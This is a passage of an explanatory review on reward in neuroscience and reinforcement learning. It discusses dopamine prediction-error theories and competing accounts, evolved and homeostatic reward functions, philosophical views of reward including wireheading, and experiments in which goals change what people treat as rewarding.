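A steady rise in dopamine towards an expected reward looks like a value, since a fully expected reward should produce no errors on the way. Kato and Morita (2016), in *Forgetting in Reinforcement Learning Links Sustained Dopamine Signals to Motivation*, show that it could be an error after all if learned values fade. Take the tone and the juice again, with a learning rate of 0.5, and let the tone's value fade by 10% between trials. It then settles at 0.82 before each trial, and the juice goes on producing an error of 0.18 however long the training lasts. (Dudhabhate and Costa mention another explanation: errors will also stay positive if estimated value rises more steeply near the goal than discounting alone would make it.)

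In Kato and Morita's simulations, forgetting helps the agent, which can go forward or stay put at each of six steps. Without forgetting, the values of going and staying all approach the value of the reward, and the agent often stays put, like the agent in the corridor with no discounting. With some forgetting, the values of actions it doesn't take fade, and going forward remains the better option. When Kato and Morita cut the effect of errors to a quarter, the steps furthest from the goal lost most of their value. Similarly, in a maze with a large reward behind a barrier and a small one in the open, rats with normal dopamine climb the barrier, while rats with depleted dopamine settle for the small reward.

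So sustained dopamine and its effects on effort do not refute the error theory. But forgetting doesn't explain why dopamine release rises when firing does not. That rise and the immediate effect on licking make it hard to argue that dopamine only drives learning.

### Learning backwards from the reward

In temporal-difference learning, an animal learns to predict what will follow a cue. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the animal instead looks back after each reward to learn what precedes rewards more often than expected by chance. This takes less work than predicting what follows every cue, because rewards are rarer than sights and sounds.

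The animal can still turn what it learns into a prediction. Suppose it hears 20 tones an hour and gets 10 rewards an hour, each shortly after a tone. Looking back, a tone came before every reward. Looking forward, a tone leads to a reward with a probability of

$$P(\text{reward}\mid\text{tone}) = P(\text{tone}\mid\text{reward}) \times \frac{\text{rewards per hour}}{\text{tones per hour}} = 1 \times \frac{10}{20} = 0.5$$

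In this theory, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. Rewards are such events from the start, and a cue becomes one once the animal has learned that it causes reward. The theory gives the same results as prediction errors in many classic experiments, blocking among them, so Jeong and colleagues devised eleven tests in which the two should differ. They measured dopamine release in the accumbens core of mice, where the evidence for prediction errors is strongest. Five of the tests give a good idea of the rest:

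| Situation | If dopamine is a prediction error | What dopamine did |
|---|---|---|
| Mice new to the experiment get sugar water at random times | The response to sugar shrinks a little as they come to expect it | It grew in every mouse |
| The wait since the last sugar varies | Sugar that comes sooner gives a larger response | A longer wait gave a larger response |
| The delay from tone to sugar goes from 3 to 9 seconds | The response to the tone falls | No significant change |
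| Sugar stops following the tone | The response to the tone disappears as the mice stop licking | It outlasted the licking |
| A second tone sounds before the sugar for the first has come | The second tone gives a negative response | It gave a small positive response |

All eleven results went against the prediction-error model. But the model's predictions depend on how one defines the mouse's states. For instance, a model in which the second tone restarts the wait makes different predictions from one that tracks both tones. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out every possible choice of states. They see this flexibility as a weakness of the prediction-error theory, since a theory that can fit any result can't be tested.

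In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025), mice learned that an odour led to water on 75% of trials. One group then received extra water without warning between these trials, while another received it after a different odour. The first odour predicted water as well as before, but licking and the dopamine response to that odour fell in the group with unannounced water and didn't change in the other group. This conflicts with the causal theory, because a smaller share of the rewards came after the first odour in both groups.

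A prediction-error model can explain the difference if it assigns a value to the time between trials. Unannounced water makes this time more valuable, so the odour brings a smaller improvement. Water that follows another odour comes later, so discounting reduces how much it adds to the value of this time. In this model, the odour kept its value while its prediction error shrank, and the mice's licking followed the error. Hennig and colleagues started from this observation and looked for an immediate effect of dopamine on licking.

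Other tests favour Jeong and colleagues. Garr, Cheng and Jeong (2024), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, also weakened the relation between a cue and its reward, and found that the causal model fitted dopamine better than a standard reinforcement learning model did. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) reports that after a cue stopped leading to reward, animals that still got rewards after a second cue were later slower to relearn the first. The animals apparently learned from each of these rewards that the first cue had not come before it. Inhibiting dopamine when these rewards arrived protected the memory of the first cue.

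Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, compared mice that had one minute between trials with mice that had ten. The first group needed an average of 94 trials before they licked in response to the tone, and the second needed 8.8. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second. With ten times the spacing, the mice learned about ten times as much per trial, so total training time was about the same. The causal model predicts this because it assumes that learning happens at each reward and scales with the time since the last one. Standard temporal-difference models don't specify the learning rate, so a modeller could set it in proportion to the spacing, but the models provide no reason for doing so.

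Neither theory explains all the results. The disagreement is also narrower than the title of Jeong and colleagues' paper suggests. They write that their theory is compatible with prediction errors in general, and it includes prediction errors about how often events occur.

### Sizes, delays and actions

The standard model has a single value for each state and a single error, which all dopamine neurons share. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues proposed that different neurons learn different values for the same cue, some optimistic and some pessimistic. Suppose a tone leads to either 1 or 9 drops of juice with equal probability. A neuron that learns equally from good and bad surprises settles on the average of 5. If it learns three times as fast from good surprises, its prediction $V$ settles where the two pulls balance:

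$$3(9 - V) = V - 1, \qquad\text{so } V = 7$$

With the opposite bias, the prediction settles at 3 drops. When 5 drops arrive, the optimistic neuron signals less reward than predicted and the pessimistic one signals more. Together, such neurons can represent the whole range of likely rewards, not just the average.

Dabney and colleagues found this spread in recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of water at random. Neurons differed in the amount at which their response switched from a dip to a burst. Those with a higher switching point also responded more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones, as the theory requires, which suggests that the spread isn't just a difference in sensitivity.

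Campbell and colleagues suggest that dopamine neurons also differ in how steeply they discount future rewards, because each neuron's discount factor depends on the balance of excitation and inhibition in its inputs. This might explain why people and animals discount the near future more steeply than the far future, which a single discount factor can't produce. If half the neurons have a discount factor of 0.9 per second and half have 0.3, a reward's value, averaged across the neurons, falls by 40% when the reward moves from now to one second away, but only by about 10% when it moves from five seconds away to six. Nobody has yet tested whether this circuit determines how patient a mouse is.

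Some dopamine neurons may signal errors about actions. An *action prediction error* is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly that action was predicted in that situation, regardless of reward. The first time a rat turns left at a sound, the error is large, and it strengthens the link between the sound and turning left. After a hundred left turns at that sound, the error is small. Such a signal would make the animal more likely to repeat what it did before, so a habit could form without any representation of an outcome. In 2025 Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues found a signal of this kind at the rear of the striatum in mice that sorted sounds by moving left or right. This signal can't lead an animal to reward by itself, because it strengthens bad actions as much as good ones. Greenstreet and colleagues think that reward prediction errors first select the right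 action and action prediction errors then make it stable.

### Errors about neutral events

Dopamine neurons also respond when a reward changes in kind but not in value, for instance when one food replaces another that the animal likes equally well. The standard theory could explain this if the brain keeps a separate value for each kind of reward, but that would not explain responses to events that have no value.

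New sights and sounds trigger dopamine release. Kutlu (2022) found that in mice this response fades as a neutral cue becomes familiar, and that strengthening or weakening the response with a laser changes how well the mice later learn about the cue. But novelty is a property of one event. To show that dopamine signals prediction errors about neutral events, researchers had to show that its release depends on whether one event predicts another.

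Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, used a three-phase procedure called *sensory preconditioning*. First, rats heard four sounds in two pairs, A followed by B and C followed by D, with no reward. Then B came with food and D did not. In the last phase, the rats heard A and C again. Food had never followed either sound, but the rats visited the food port more during A than during C. They must have learned that A leads to B in the first phase, when neither sound had any value.

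Costa and colleagues measured dopamine in the accumbens and part of the dorsal striatum throughout the experiment. In the first phase, all four sounds triggered dopamine release, and the responses faded with repetition, as they would if dopamine signaled novelty. But the responses to B and D, which the rats could predict, faded faster and further than those to A and C.

Two further experiments tested whether prediction was the reason. Costa and colleagues reversed the order of the sounds for five new rats, so that B came before A and D before C. The responses to B and D returned at once, even though the sounds were as familiar as before. For six other rats, they changed the pairings, so that D followed A and B followed C. B and D still came second, after a sound the rats knew, but not the one they had followed before. Dopamine rose again, though more slowly, over one to three seconds. In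 the second phase, dopamine in the same places behaved like an ordinary reward prediction error.

The dopamine response to a new sound could still reflect value, because the sound might turn out to be useful. Costa and colleagues argue that A and C would then have triggered more and more dopamine, as B did once it predicted food. But the value of a new sound could fade as the sound becomes familiar. The swap is harder to explain by value alone. D was no newer and no more useful than B, so an error about value should have been the same whichever of the two followed A.

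In the last phase, dopamine release was surprisingly about equal for A and C, although the rats behaved differently. *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* reported stronger firing for A in a similar task, so this may be another case in which dopamine release doesn't match neuron firing. When Costa and colleagues inactivated the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes that helps animals work out what leads to what, the rats no longer favoured A and their dopamine response to A fell.

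These recordings do not show that dopamine caused the rats to learn the pairs, but earlier experiments had shown that stimulating dopamine neurons can help such learning and inhibiting them can prevent it. *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning* (Seitz, Hoang and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result when the reward comes before the cue. Rats normally learn about such a cue, but not if the experimenter inhibits their dopamine neurons during the transition from reward to cue. The cue comes too late to predict that reward, so Seitz and colleagues also interpret dopamine errors as a general teaching signal.

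### A value system in the midbrain?

An animal's goals may describe what its value system favours, but the midbrain is a poor candidate for where that system stores what things are worth. Evidence suggests that the striatum stores at least some learned values, and midbrain dopamine neurons mostly send it information about change. These neurons are better described as part of a loop in which the brain uses values to compute prediction errors, then uses those errors to correct the values.

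The loop also uses more than a record of past reward. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, let rats eat their fill of either food or sugar solution and then choose between the two. Dopamine release quickly fell for the reward they'd had enough of, and returned to its old pattern once they were hungry again. A stored value would have changed only after new trials each time. Like the lever pressing of a rat that passes the devaluation test, dopamine release here depended on what the outcome was worth to the rat at the time.

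This partly fits Rolf and Asada's view that goals summarise reward and value, because errors of this kind could train the values from which an agent extracts its goals. But a rat that goes to the food port when it hears A is using an association it learned before any reward was involved, and dopamine probably helped it learn that too. An animal needs such knowledge of what leads to what in order to pursue a goal, and this knowledge is not a summary of reward.

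The loop also doesn't determine what counts as a reward. In Campbell and colleagues' experiment, the mice's dopamine neurons came to respond in anticipation of a laser pulse, much as they do for water. Something outside the loop has to make water rewarding to a thirsty mouse, and less so to one that has just drunk.

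## Where does an animal's reward come from?

A program that learns to play a video game can use the score as its reward, but a thirsty mouse's environment provides no such signal. The mouse can feel water on its tongue, but it has no sense organ for reward, so it has to work out how good the water is from what it senses. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, call this the *reward paradox*: reinforcement learning treats reward as something the environment gives the agent, while an animal must compute it. Barto avoids the paradox by counting the circuits that compute reward as part of the agent's environment. The equations then still apply, but this doesn't explain why those circuits reward water and not sand.

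### Rewards that evolution might favour

Evolution is part of the answer, because animals that found water rewarding were more likely to survive and breed. One might conclude that the best reward for an animal is simply its *fitness*, meaning its success in reproducing. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, show that this is wrong for an agent that has to learn. They define the optimal reward function for an agent as

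$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,F(h_r)\,]$$

Here $h_r$ is everything that happens to the agent while it learns from the reward function $r$, $F$ gives the fitness of that life, and the average is over the environments the agent might find itself in. The agent receives only the reward, not the fitness, which is assigned from outside to its whole life.

In their main simulation, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares divided by walls. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, but the corners differ between environments. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

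Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. This one produced the highest fitness:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. It includes a penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty, although thirst doesn't count directly towards fitness. The best reward function based on fitness alone could distinguish only between steps with and without hunger. Many reward functions did better, and all of those penalised thirst. But when the penalty was too large, the agent drank so often that it ate too little.

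An agent with unlimited time would not need the penalty for thirst, because it would eventually learn to value drinking as a step towards eating. But the agent has to learn this afresh in each environment. Thirst is a hindrance in all of them, so the agent learns faster if it is penalized for thirst directly. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, also argue that rewards which differ from the designer's own goal can help an agent overcome its limitations.

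In a second simulation, the food was in two boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening a box. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best reward function penalised the agent less for being hungry next to a box that had just opened than for being hungry anywhere else. The agent therefore spent the first half of its life opening boxes, and could exploit the food as soon as it appeared. An agent rewarded only for fitness had to start learning at that point. So evolution could favour a reward for something like play, even if playing brings no benefit until much later.

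These simulations don't show that evolution would find such rewards, because Singh and colleagues tested every candidate on a list. They also gave the agent ready-made signals for hunger and thirst. An animal has many needs at once, some stronger than others, and has to combine them somehow.

### Reward as a reduction in need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a formula for combining them. "Homeostatic" refers to the way the body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Each quantity $i$ has a present level $h_i$ and a setpoint $h_i^*$, which is the desired level. The animal's *drive* is its overall distance from the setpoints:

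$$D(H) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n}$$

With $m$ and $n$ both equal to 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance. (The paper gives 1 for both, but that would simply add up the deficits.) If an outcome changes the levels by $K$, its reward is the amount by which the drive falls:

$$r = D(H) - D(H + K)$$

Suppose an animal is 1 unit short of food and 3 units short of water. Its distance from the setpoints is $\sqrt{1^2+3^2}$, or 3.16. One unit of food would remove the food deficit completely, but only reduce the distance to 3.00. One unit of water reduces it to 2.24, so water is the better reward. If the animal goes on drinking, its rewards change as follows:

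| Unit of water | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.16 | 2.24 | 0.93 |
| Second | 2.24 | 1.41 | 0.82 |
| Third | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Fourth | 1.00 | 1.41 | −0.41 |

The fourth unit is punishing because the animal no longer lacks water, so drinking more moves it away from the setpoint. The reward for a unit of food has also risen from 0.16 to 1.00, though the animal is no hungrier, because thirst no longer suppresses that reward. Keramati and Gutkin compare this suppression to how hunger reduces sexual behaviour in animals.

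With straight-line distance, though, an animal that lacked only water would get the same reward for every unit of water until it reached the setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin therefore prefer $n > m > 1$, so that water becomes less rewarding as thirst decreases, even if the animal needs nothing else. This also makes the animal averse to risk, because one large deficit is worse than several small ones.

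They then prove that an animal that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the setpoints. Let $D_0$ be the drive at the start, $D_1$ the drive one step later, and so on until the animal reaches the setpoints. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\,(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \dots)$$

The animal can't change $D_0$, so it can increase the sum only by reducing the discounted deviations in the brackets. This works only if $\gamma$ is below 1. For example, an animal with a drive of 3 can drink now, or let its drive rise to 10 and then drink. Without discounting, it earns 3 either way, because waiting loses 7 and then gains 10. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, it earns only 2 by waiting.

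The reward resembles potential-based shaping, with closeness to the setpoints as the potential. But the reward formula does not discount the next state's potential, so the penalty for a deviation does not fully cancel out when future reward is discounted. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals have to discount future reward to stay healthy. This conclusion depends on defining reward as a change in drive. If the animal instead received a penalty equal to its drive at every step, it would have a reason to drink soon even without discounting.

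### Anticipation and taste

The idea that reward is a reduction in need goes back to the psychologist Clark Hull, whose drive-reduction theory was dominant in the 1940s and 1950s. One problem was that animals sometimes move away from a setpoint on purpose. In one experiment, rats received a cue followed by an injection of alcohol every day. The alcohol lowered their body temperature considerably on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day they got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. The rats had evidently learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learns to do the same because value depends on later deviations from the setpoint as well as immediate ones, and warming up slightly before the alcohol prevents a bigger drop afterwards.

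Another problem was that food injected into a vein reduces need but usually isn't rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin reply that an animal can't wait for digestion before it learns, so it uses taste and smell to estimate what the food will do for it. The reward depends on this estimate, while the later state of the body depends on what the animal absorbs. This fits an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water into the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount into the stomach. When the water came by both routes, the animals stopped after the same total amount, however it was split between them.

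Estimates can be wrong. Saccharin tastes sweet but contains no energy, so an animal that works for it may be overestimating its effect. For very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin add a constant bonus $T$ to the reward. If drive is the squared distance from a single setpoint, the bonus has the same effect as raising the setpoint by $T/2K$, where $K$ is the nutrition in each portion. The simulated agent overeats, and it overshoots the original setpoint most when the food is very tasty but low in nutrition. The proof that seeking reward keeps the body stable therefore holds only if the estimates are right on average.

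Some physiological evidence supports the theory. The hormone ghrelin, which signals hunger, excites dopamine neurons, whereas leptin and insulin, which reflect the body's stores of fat and carbohydrate, inhibit them. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies the theory to dopamine responses to the taste of salt, which depend on whether the animal needs sodium. But the same facts may fit a theory without reward. In *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* (2015), Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston treat setpoints as expectations that evolution has built into the animal. A hungry animal senses less sugar in its blood than it expects and acts to remove the mismatch. Keramati and Gutkin regard the drive in their model as equivalent to the "surprise" that such an animal minimises,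 though in their model the animal can reach the setpoints only by computing a reward.

### Setpoints for money and careers

Keramati and Gutkin say their theory covers only rewards for which the body has a regulatory system, so it excludes novelty and the company of others. Juechems and Summerfield want to extend it. They point out that a hamburger's reward value depends on more than hunger, since it may be low for someone nervous about an exam or for a committed vegetarian. One can treat an empty stomach as part of the agent's environment, but they find it harder to treat a moral conviction that way.

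They propose that people learn *cognitive setpoints*, such as a desired level of financial security, moral worth or professional status. Reward is then progress towards these setpoints, calculated in the same way as for food and water. A school student who decides to become a lawyer adopts one state as her goal, so she doesn't have to compare every possible future. Getting into law school is rewarding because it brings her closer to that goal. This reverses Rolf and Asada's view, in which the reward comes first and the goal describes it.

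Some of the evidence is about money, which might seem to have no setpoint, as rich people often want more. Juechems and Summerfield cite a study of New York taxi drivers, who tended to stop work once they had earned a fixed amount, even on days when customers were plentiful. They also describe a brain-scanning experiment in which people made a series of unrelated gambles. The best strategy was to judge each gamble separately, yet activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex tracked how much the participants had won so far. This suggests the brain keeps a record of wealth even when the task doesn't require it. The theory requires such a record, but it also requires a setpoint for wealth, which this experiment doesn't show.

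In a third study, participants filled a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and their earnings depended on whichever animal they had fewer of. They tended to choose the scarcer animal, and activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex reflected how far each choice restored the balance. The study is less convincing than it looks, because the rules paid participants for balance and someone who cared only about money would have made similar choices. Juechems and Summerfield mention a related weakness, that both animals ultimately counted as money.

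They don't claim that all reward works this way. They concede that some behaviour is due to liking alone, as when people take an extra bite of dessert when they are full, or stay at a party after they have done their social duty.

A bigger difficulty is explaining where the setpoints come from. Evolution can provide one for hydration, but not one for becoming a lawyer. If people choose their goals for the reward they expect, the explanation becomes circular in the same way that Molinaro and Collins accept. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge this problem and say that nobody knows how people compute their goals. They suggest that people may adopt complex goals as a means of meeting simple needs, that other goals come from friends and advertisers, and that the process is partly arbitrary.

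*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) shows how one person could acquire goals from another. In its simulation, a caregiver rewards an agent for reaching a green square, then leaves after 6,000 episodes. An ordinary learning agent soon stops going to the square, because each step forward carries a small penalty and no reward offsets it. A second agent, which learned to predict the caregiver's rewards while the caregiver was present, now uses its predictions as rewards. It keeps reaching the square as often as if the caregiver were still there, and it can use these rewards to learn its way around new obstacles.

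When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave the model only a twelfth of the data, the agent went round in loops that earned it more and more internal reward while it reached the square less often, so a badly learned goal can be worse than a weak one. Their proposal also breaks the circle only by assuming an innate reward, since the agent must already find the caregiver's approval rewarding. And they designed the agent to switch to its own predictions when the caregiver leaves, so the simulation shows what internalising a goal could achieve but doesn't show that children do it.

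### Signal, goal or evidence

Philosophers have asked what, if anything, in a person corresponds to the reward in the equations. De Font-Reaulx (*Evidentialism about Reward*, 2026) thinks the question is hard because reward has to be both a simple signal that a brain can learn from and what the agent is ultimately trying to get. He compares three answers.

*Nativists* identify reward with innate signals triggered by things like high-calorie food, sex and injury. This suits the first job well, and it avoids a regress because nobody has to learn the signals. But if the signals are also what people ultimately want, science and love are only ways of getting them. De Font-Reaulx calls this the problem of reductionism. A nativist could reply that the list of innate rewards may be long. Evolution might have produced rewards for exploring, as the simulation with the boxes suggests, and perhaps for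 company too. That makes the view less crude, but it still implies that a parent cares for a child for the sake of a signal.

Wireheading is a more serious problem for nativists. If the reward signal is itself the goal, the best possible life consists of pressing a button that produces it. The rats that preferred an electric current to food came close to this, but people tend to regard such behaviour as a disorder and can sometimes resist it. A nativist can reply, as Castelfranchi does about pleasure, that people learn what to pursue from the signal but don't pursue the signal itself. But then innate signals explain only how people learn what to pursue, and the goals themselves must be something else.

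On the *goal-based* view, reward is the satisfaction of goals that a person has acquired and wants for their own sake, such as the well-being of one's children. De Font-Reaulx attributes this view to Juechems and Summerfield and to Molinaro and Collins, who review experiments in which a person's goal changes what counts as a reward. Reductionism is no problem here, as the child's well-being is an end in itself. Nor does the view recommend the button, because a parent wants the child to be well, not just to feel that the child is well. (A brain can only measure progress by its own estimate, however, so self-deception could still produce the reward.)

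The goal-based view faces a regress. Learning a new ultimate goal seems to require a standard for judging it better than others, and ultimate goals were meant to provide that standard. Innate signals could supply it for a person's first goals, and approval could supply it for later ones. But reward would then be two different things, and de Font-Reaulx doubts that satisfying a sophisticated goal and tasting calories can play the same role in learning.

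His own answer, *evidentialism*, is that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, *basic value*, which the mind tries to maximise. He compares them to signals from the eye, which help a person judge how far away an object is, though the judgment is about the object and not the eye. An agent can also revise its estimate of basic value without a new reward signal. For example, somebody who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

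*We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* gives a fuller example of the same idea. A diner enjoys a dish called escamoles, then feels disgust on learning that it is ant larvae. The diner then realises that people have an automatic aversion to putting insects in their mouths. The disgust probably comes from that aversion, so it is poor evidence about what the diner values, and the dish regains some of its appeal.

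Evidentialism deals with the regress by keeping the target constant. People never need to acquire new ultimate goals, because they revise only their estimate of where basic value lies. Evidentialism is also less reductive than nativism, since love need not be a means to any innate signal. But de Font-Reaulx accepts that every motive aims at the same quantity, so evidentialism will not satisfy a critic who objects to a single target.

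On this view, wireheading is a mistake. Pressing the button only creates misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and someone who knows where the signal comes from can disregard it. That seems right for people who say a drug has hijacked their brain. But a comment on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* points out that other people say they like the drug and think it's great. They know where the signal comes from and still don't disregard it. An evidentialist has to say these people are wrong about what they value, which is hard to establish without an independent way to check.

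An agent can learn basic value from inaccurate signals if their errors average to zero. Suppose the basic value of a drink is 1 and the signal is sometimes 0.5 and sometimes 1.5, equally often. If the agent uses the signal in place of reward in the temporal-difference rule, its estimate will settle around 1, and will converge to 1 if the learning rate decreases suitably. If every signal is too high by 0.5, the estimate will approach 1.5 instead, however much experience the agent has. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of an agent for which healthy eating has basic value but whose signals respond to sugar, so it learns to value sugar. An agent that reasons about its evidence could correct for the bias, but only if it has another source of information that isn't misleading in the same way.

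Keramati and Gutkin's account of taste meets or fails this condition in the same circumstances. Taste is evidence about how much a food will reduce the animal's need, and saccharin's sweetness is misleading evidence. We can say what this evidence is about because physiologists can measure an animal's blood sugar independently of its reward signals. There is no such measurement for most of what people care about. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its effect on motivation and leaves open whether anything in the world makes an estimate of it correct. He imagines Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness, and says we can explain Kurt's behaviour even if holiness doesn't exist.

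That may explain what Kurt does, but it doesn't show that his signals mislead him. If nothing makes one estimate of holiness more accurate than another, no signal can be too high or too low. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* suggests that values are like a fictional character, whom people can have beliefs about but can see only through a screen, in this case the reward signal. The comparison is awkward for evidentialists because the Harry Potter books determine what he is like, so they can't be wrong about him in the way that a biography can be wrong about a real person. If reward signals determine a person's values in the same way, they are no longer just evidence, and evidentialists lose their reason for calling the button a mistake.

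## Do goals decide what counts as a reward?

If goals only describe desires, as Rolf and Asada propose, giving people a new goal should not change what they find rewarding. Experimenters can test this by changing people's goals with a sentence of instruction while their hunger, tastes and surroundings stay the same. The results suggest that goals affect how people respond to outcomes, although it is harder to show that goals are the original source of the reward.

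### Choosing the worst item

In most experiments on choice, people pick the item they like best, so the most rewarding item is also the one that fits the task. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, separated reward from fit with the task by sometimes asking people to pick the item they liked least. Thirty people took part in each of the two main studies. Participants first rated consumer products from 0 to 10 by how much they would like to have them, then chose from sets of four.

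Earlier studies had found that people choose faster from attractive sets, such as four products rated 9, 8, 8 and 7, and researchers had explained this by the prospect of reward. Frömer and colleagues found the same effect when people had to choose the best product, but when people had to choose the worst, attractive sets slowed them down by about as much. Once the analysis included how well the products fitted the task, their overall attractiveness had no detectable effect on speed. The choices were hypothetical, but a follow-up study in which people received one of the products found the same pattern.

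The second group made their choices in a brain scanner. Frömer and colleagues looked at the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the front of the brain, because activity in both usually rises with reward. A person asked to pick the worst item might choose one rated 2 from a set where the others are rated 7. That choice is 5 points less rewarding than the alternatives, but it fits the task well. Activity rose with how well the choice fit the task, and no region tracked how much more rewarding the chosen item was than the others.

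The goal did not completely override reward, though. The same areas also responded more to attractive sets under both instructions, and how much people said they liked a set depended on the products rather than the task. The areas may also have responded to fit because the choice is easy when one item clearly suits the task, and people feel confident, which is pleasant in itself. Frömer and colleagues accept that their data do not rule this out. They studied how people compare options rather than how people learn from outcomes, so their results don't show that a goal changes reward in the sense of a teaching signal.

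### A bonus for the best available option

Goals might explain a strange result from learning experiments. In one set of experiments with 800 people, some symbols gave 10 points or nothing and others gave 1 point or nothing. People first learned to choose between symbols in fixed pairs. Later they chose between the worse symbol from one pair, which gave 10 points a quarter of the time, and the better symbol from another, which gave 1 point three-quarters of the time. The first averaged 2.5 points and the second 0.75, but people chose the first only 42% of the time.

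A common explanation is *range adaptation*, which means that people rescale each outcome so that the worst in its context counts as 0 and the best as 1. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, propose instead that people get a bonus for reaching their goal, which they assume is to pick the best option available. The reward from which people learn is then

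$$\tilde r = \omega\, g + (1-\omega)\, r$$

Here $r$ is the points, $g$ is 1 if the person picked the best available option and 0 otherwise, and $\omega$ (omega) is the weight of the goal. Molinaro and Collins call $g$ an intrinsic reward, but "internal" is a safer term, since a person can receive it without enjoying the task.

To compare the two explanations, they taught 50 people about two sets of three symbols. Each set had a low symbol worth about 14 points, a middle one worth about 50 and a high one worth about 86. On some trials, all three symbols of a set appeared together. On other trials, the middle symbol appeared with only the low one in the first set, and with only the high one in the second. The middle symbol was therefore the best option on half of its trials in the first set, but never in the second.

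Range adaptation treats the two middle symbols alike, because 50 is halfway between 14 and 86 in both sets, but the goal bonus makes them differ. If 86 points count as 1, 50 points count as 0.58. With $\omega$ at 0.46, the average in this experiment, a middle symbol yields 0.77 when it is the best available and 0.31 when it is not.

When people later had to choose between the two middle symbols, they picked the first 76% of the time. They estimated that the first was worth 56 points and the second 39. Molinaro and Collins found the same preference in a replication with 55 people.

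Range adaptation could still explain this if people treated each pair on the screen as a separate context. To test this, Molinaro and Collins ran a control study with another 50 people, in which the third symbol and its points stayed visible on every trial, even when people could not select it. The preference remained. But people might instead learn how an outcome usually ranks among those it appears with, a possibility Molinaro and Collins leave for future work. People might also have come to favour the first middle symbol because they had clicked on it more often, although this would not so easily explain their estimates of its points. Range adaptation also fitted slightly better than the goal model in one of the three older data sets.

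A more basic limitation is that everyone in the experiment presumably had the same goal, which Molinaro and Collins inferred from the task and did not vary. The results show that people learn more than an average of points, but not that what they learn beyond the average would change if their goal changed.

### Pictures that work as rewards

Other experiments do change the goal. In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* (McDougle, Ballard and colleagues, 2022), people learned from abstract pictures they had never seen before instead of from rewards such as points. The pictures produced reward-like signals in the brain's dopamine circuits. The brain scans measured blood oxygen rather than dopamine, so they don't show what the dopamine neurons themselves were doing.

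Molinaro and Collins, in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, used a similar task to find out how well people learn this way. Participants had to learn which of three keys went with each of six images, such as vegetables or monuments. At the start of a trial, they saw two abstract pictures, one labeled "Goal" and the other "Nongoal". They then saw one of the six images and pressed a key. The right key brought up the goal picture and a wrong key the other, this time without labels. In other blocks of trials, participants got +1 or +0 instead.

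Ninety people whose goal picture changed on every trial chose the right key 65% of the time when learning from the pictures and 79% when learning from points. Guessing would have given 33%, so a picture that meant nothing a few seconds earlier can guide learning, though less well than points. Another 93 people had the same goal picture throughout, and their scores were closer, at 76% with the picture and 79% with points.

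Participants had to press a separate key to "collect" each good outcome, and they rarely collected the wrong picture, so forgetting the goal explains little of the gap. The gap was smaller when the goal stayed the same, which suggests that holding a new goal in mind uses up memory that people need for learning. The pictures may also have been weaker rewards, since people said getting them felt slightly less rewarding than getting points. People who kept the same goal picture also came to like it more. They had no preference between the two pictures before the instructions, but by the end they rated the goal picture 0.65 points higher on a five-point scale.

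However, people also learn from the goal picture that they pressed the right key. They could remember "carrot, left key" as a fact and use it next time without finding the picture rewarding. The reward-like brain signals make it less likely that such memory fully explains the learning, but those signals might reflect pleasure at being right rather than at getting the picture.

### Reward function compression

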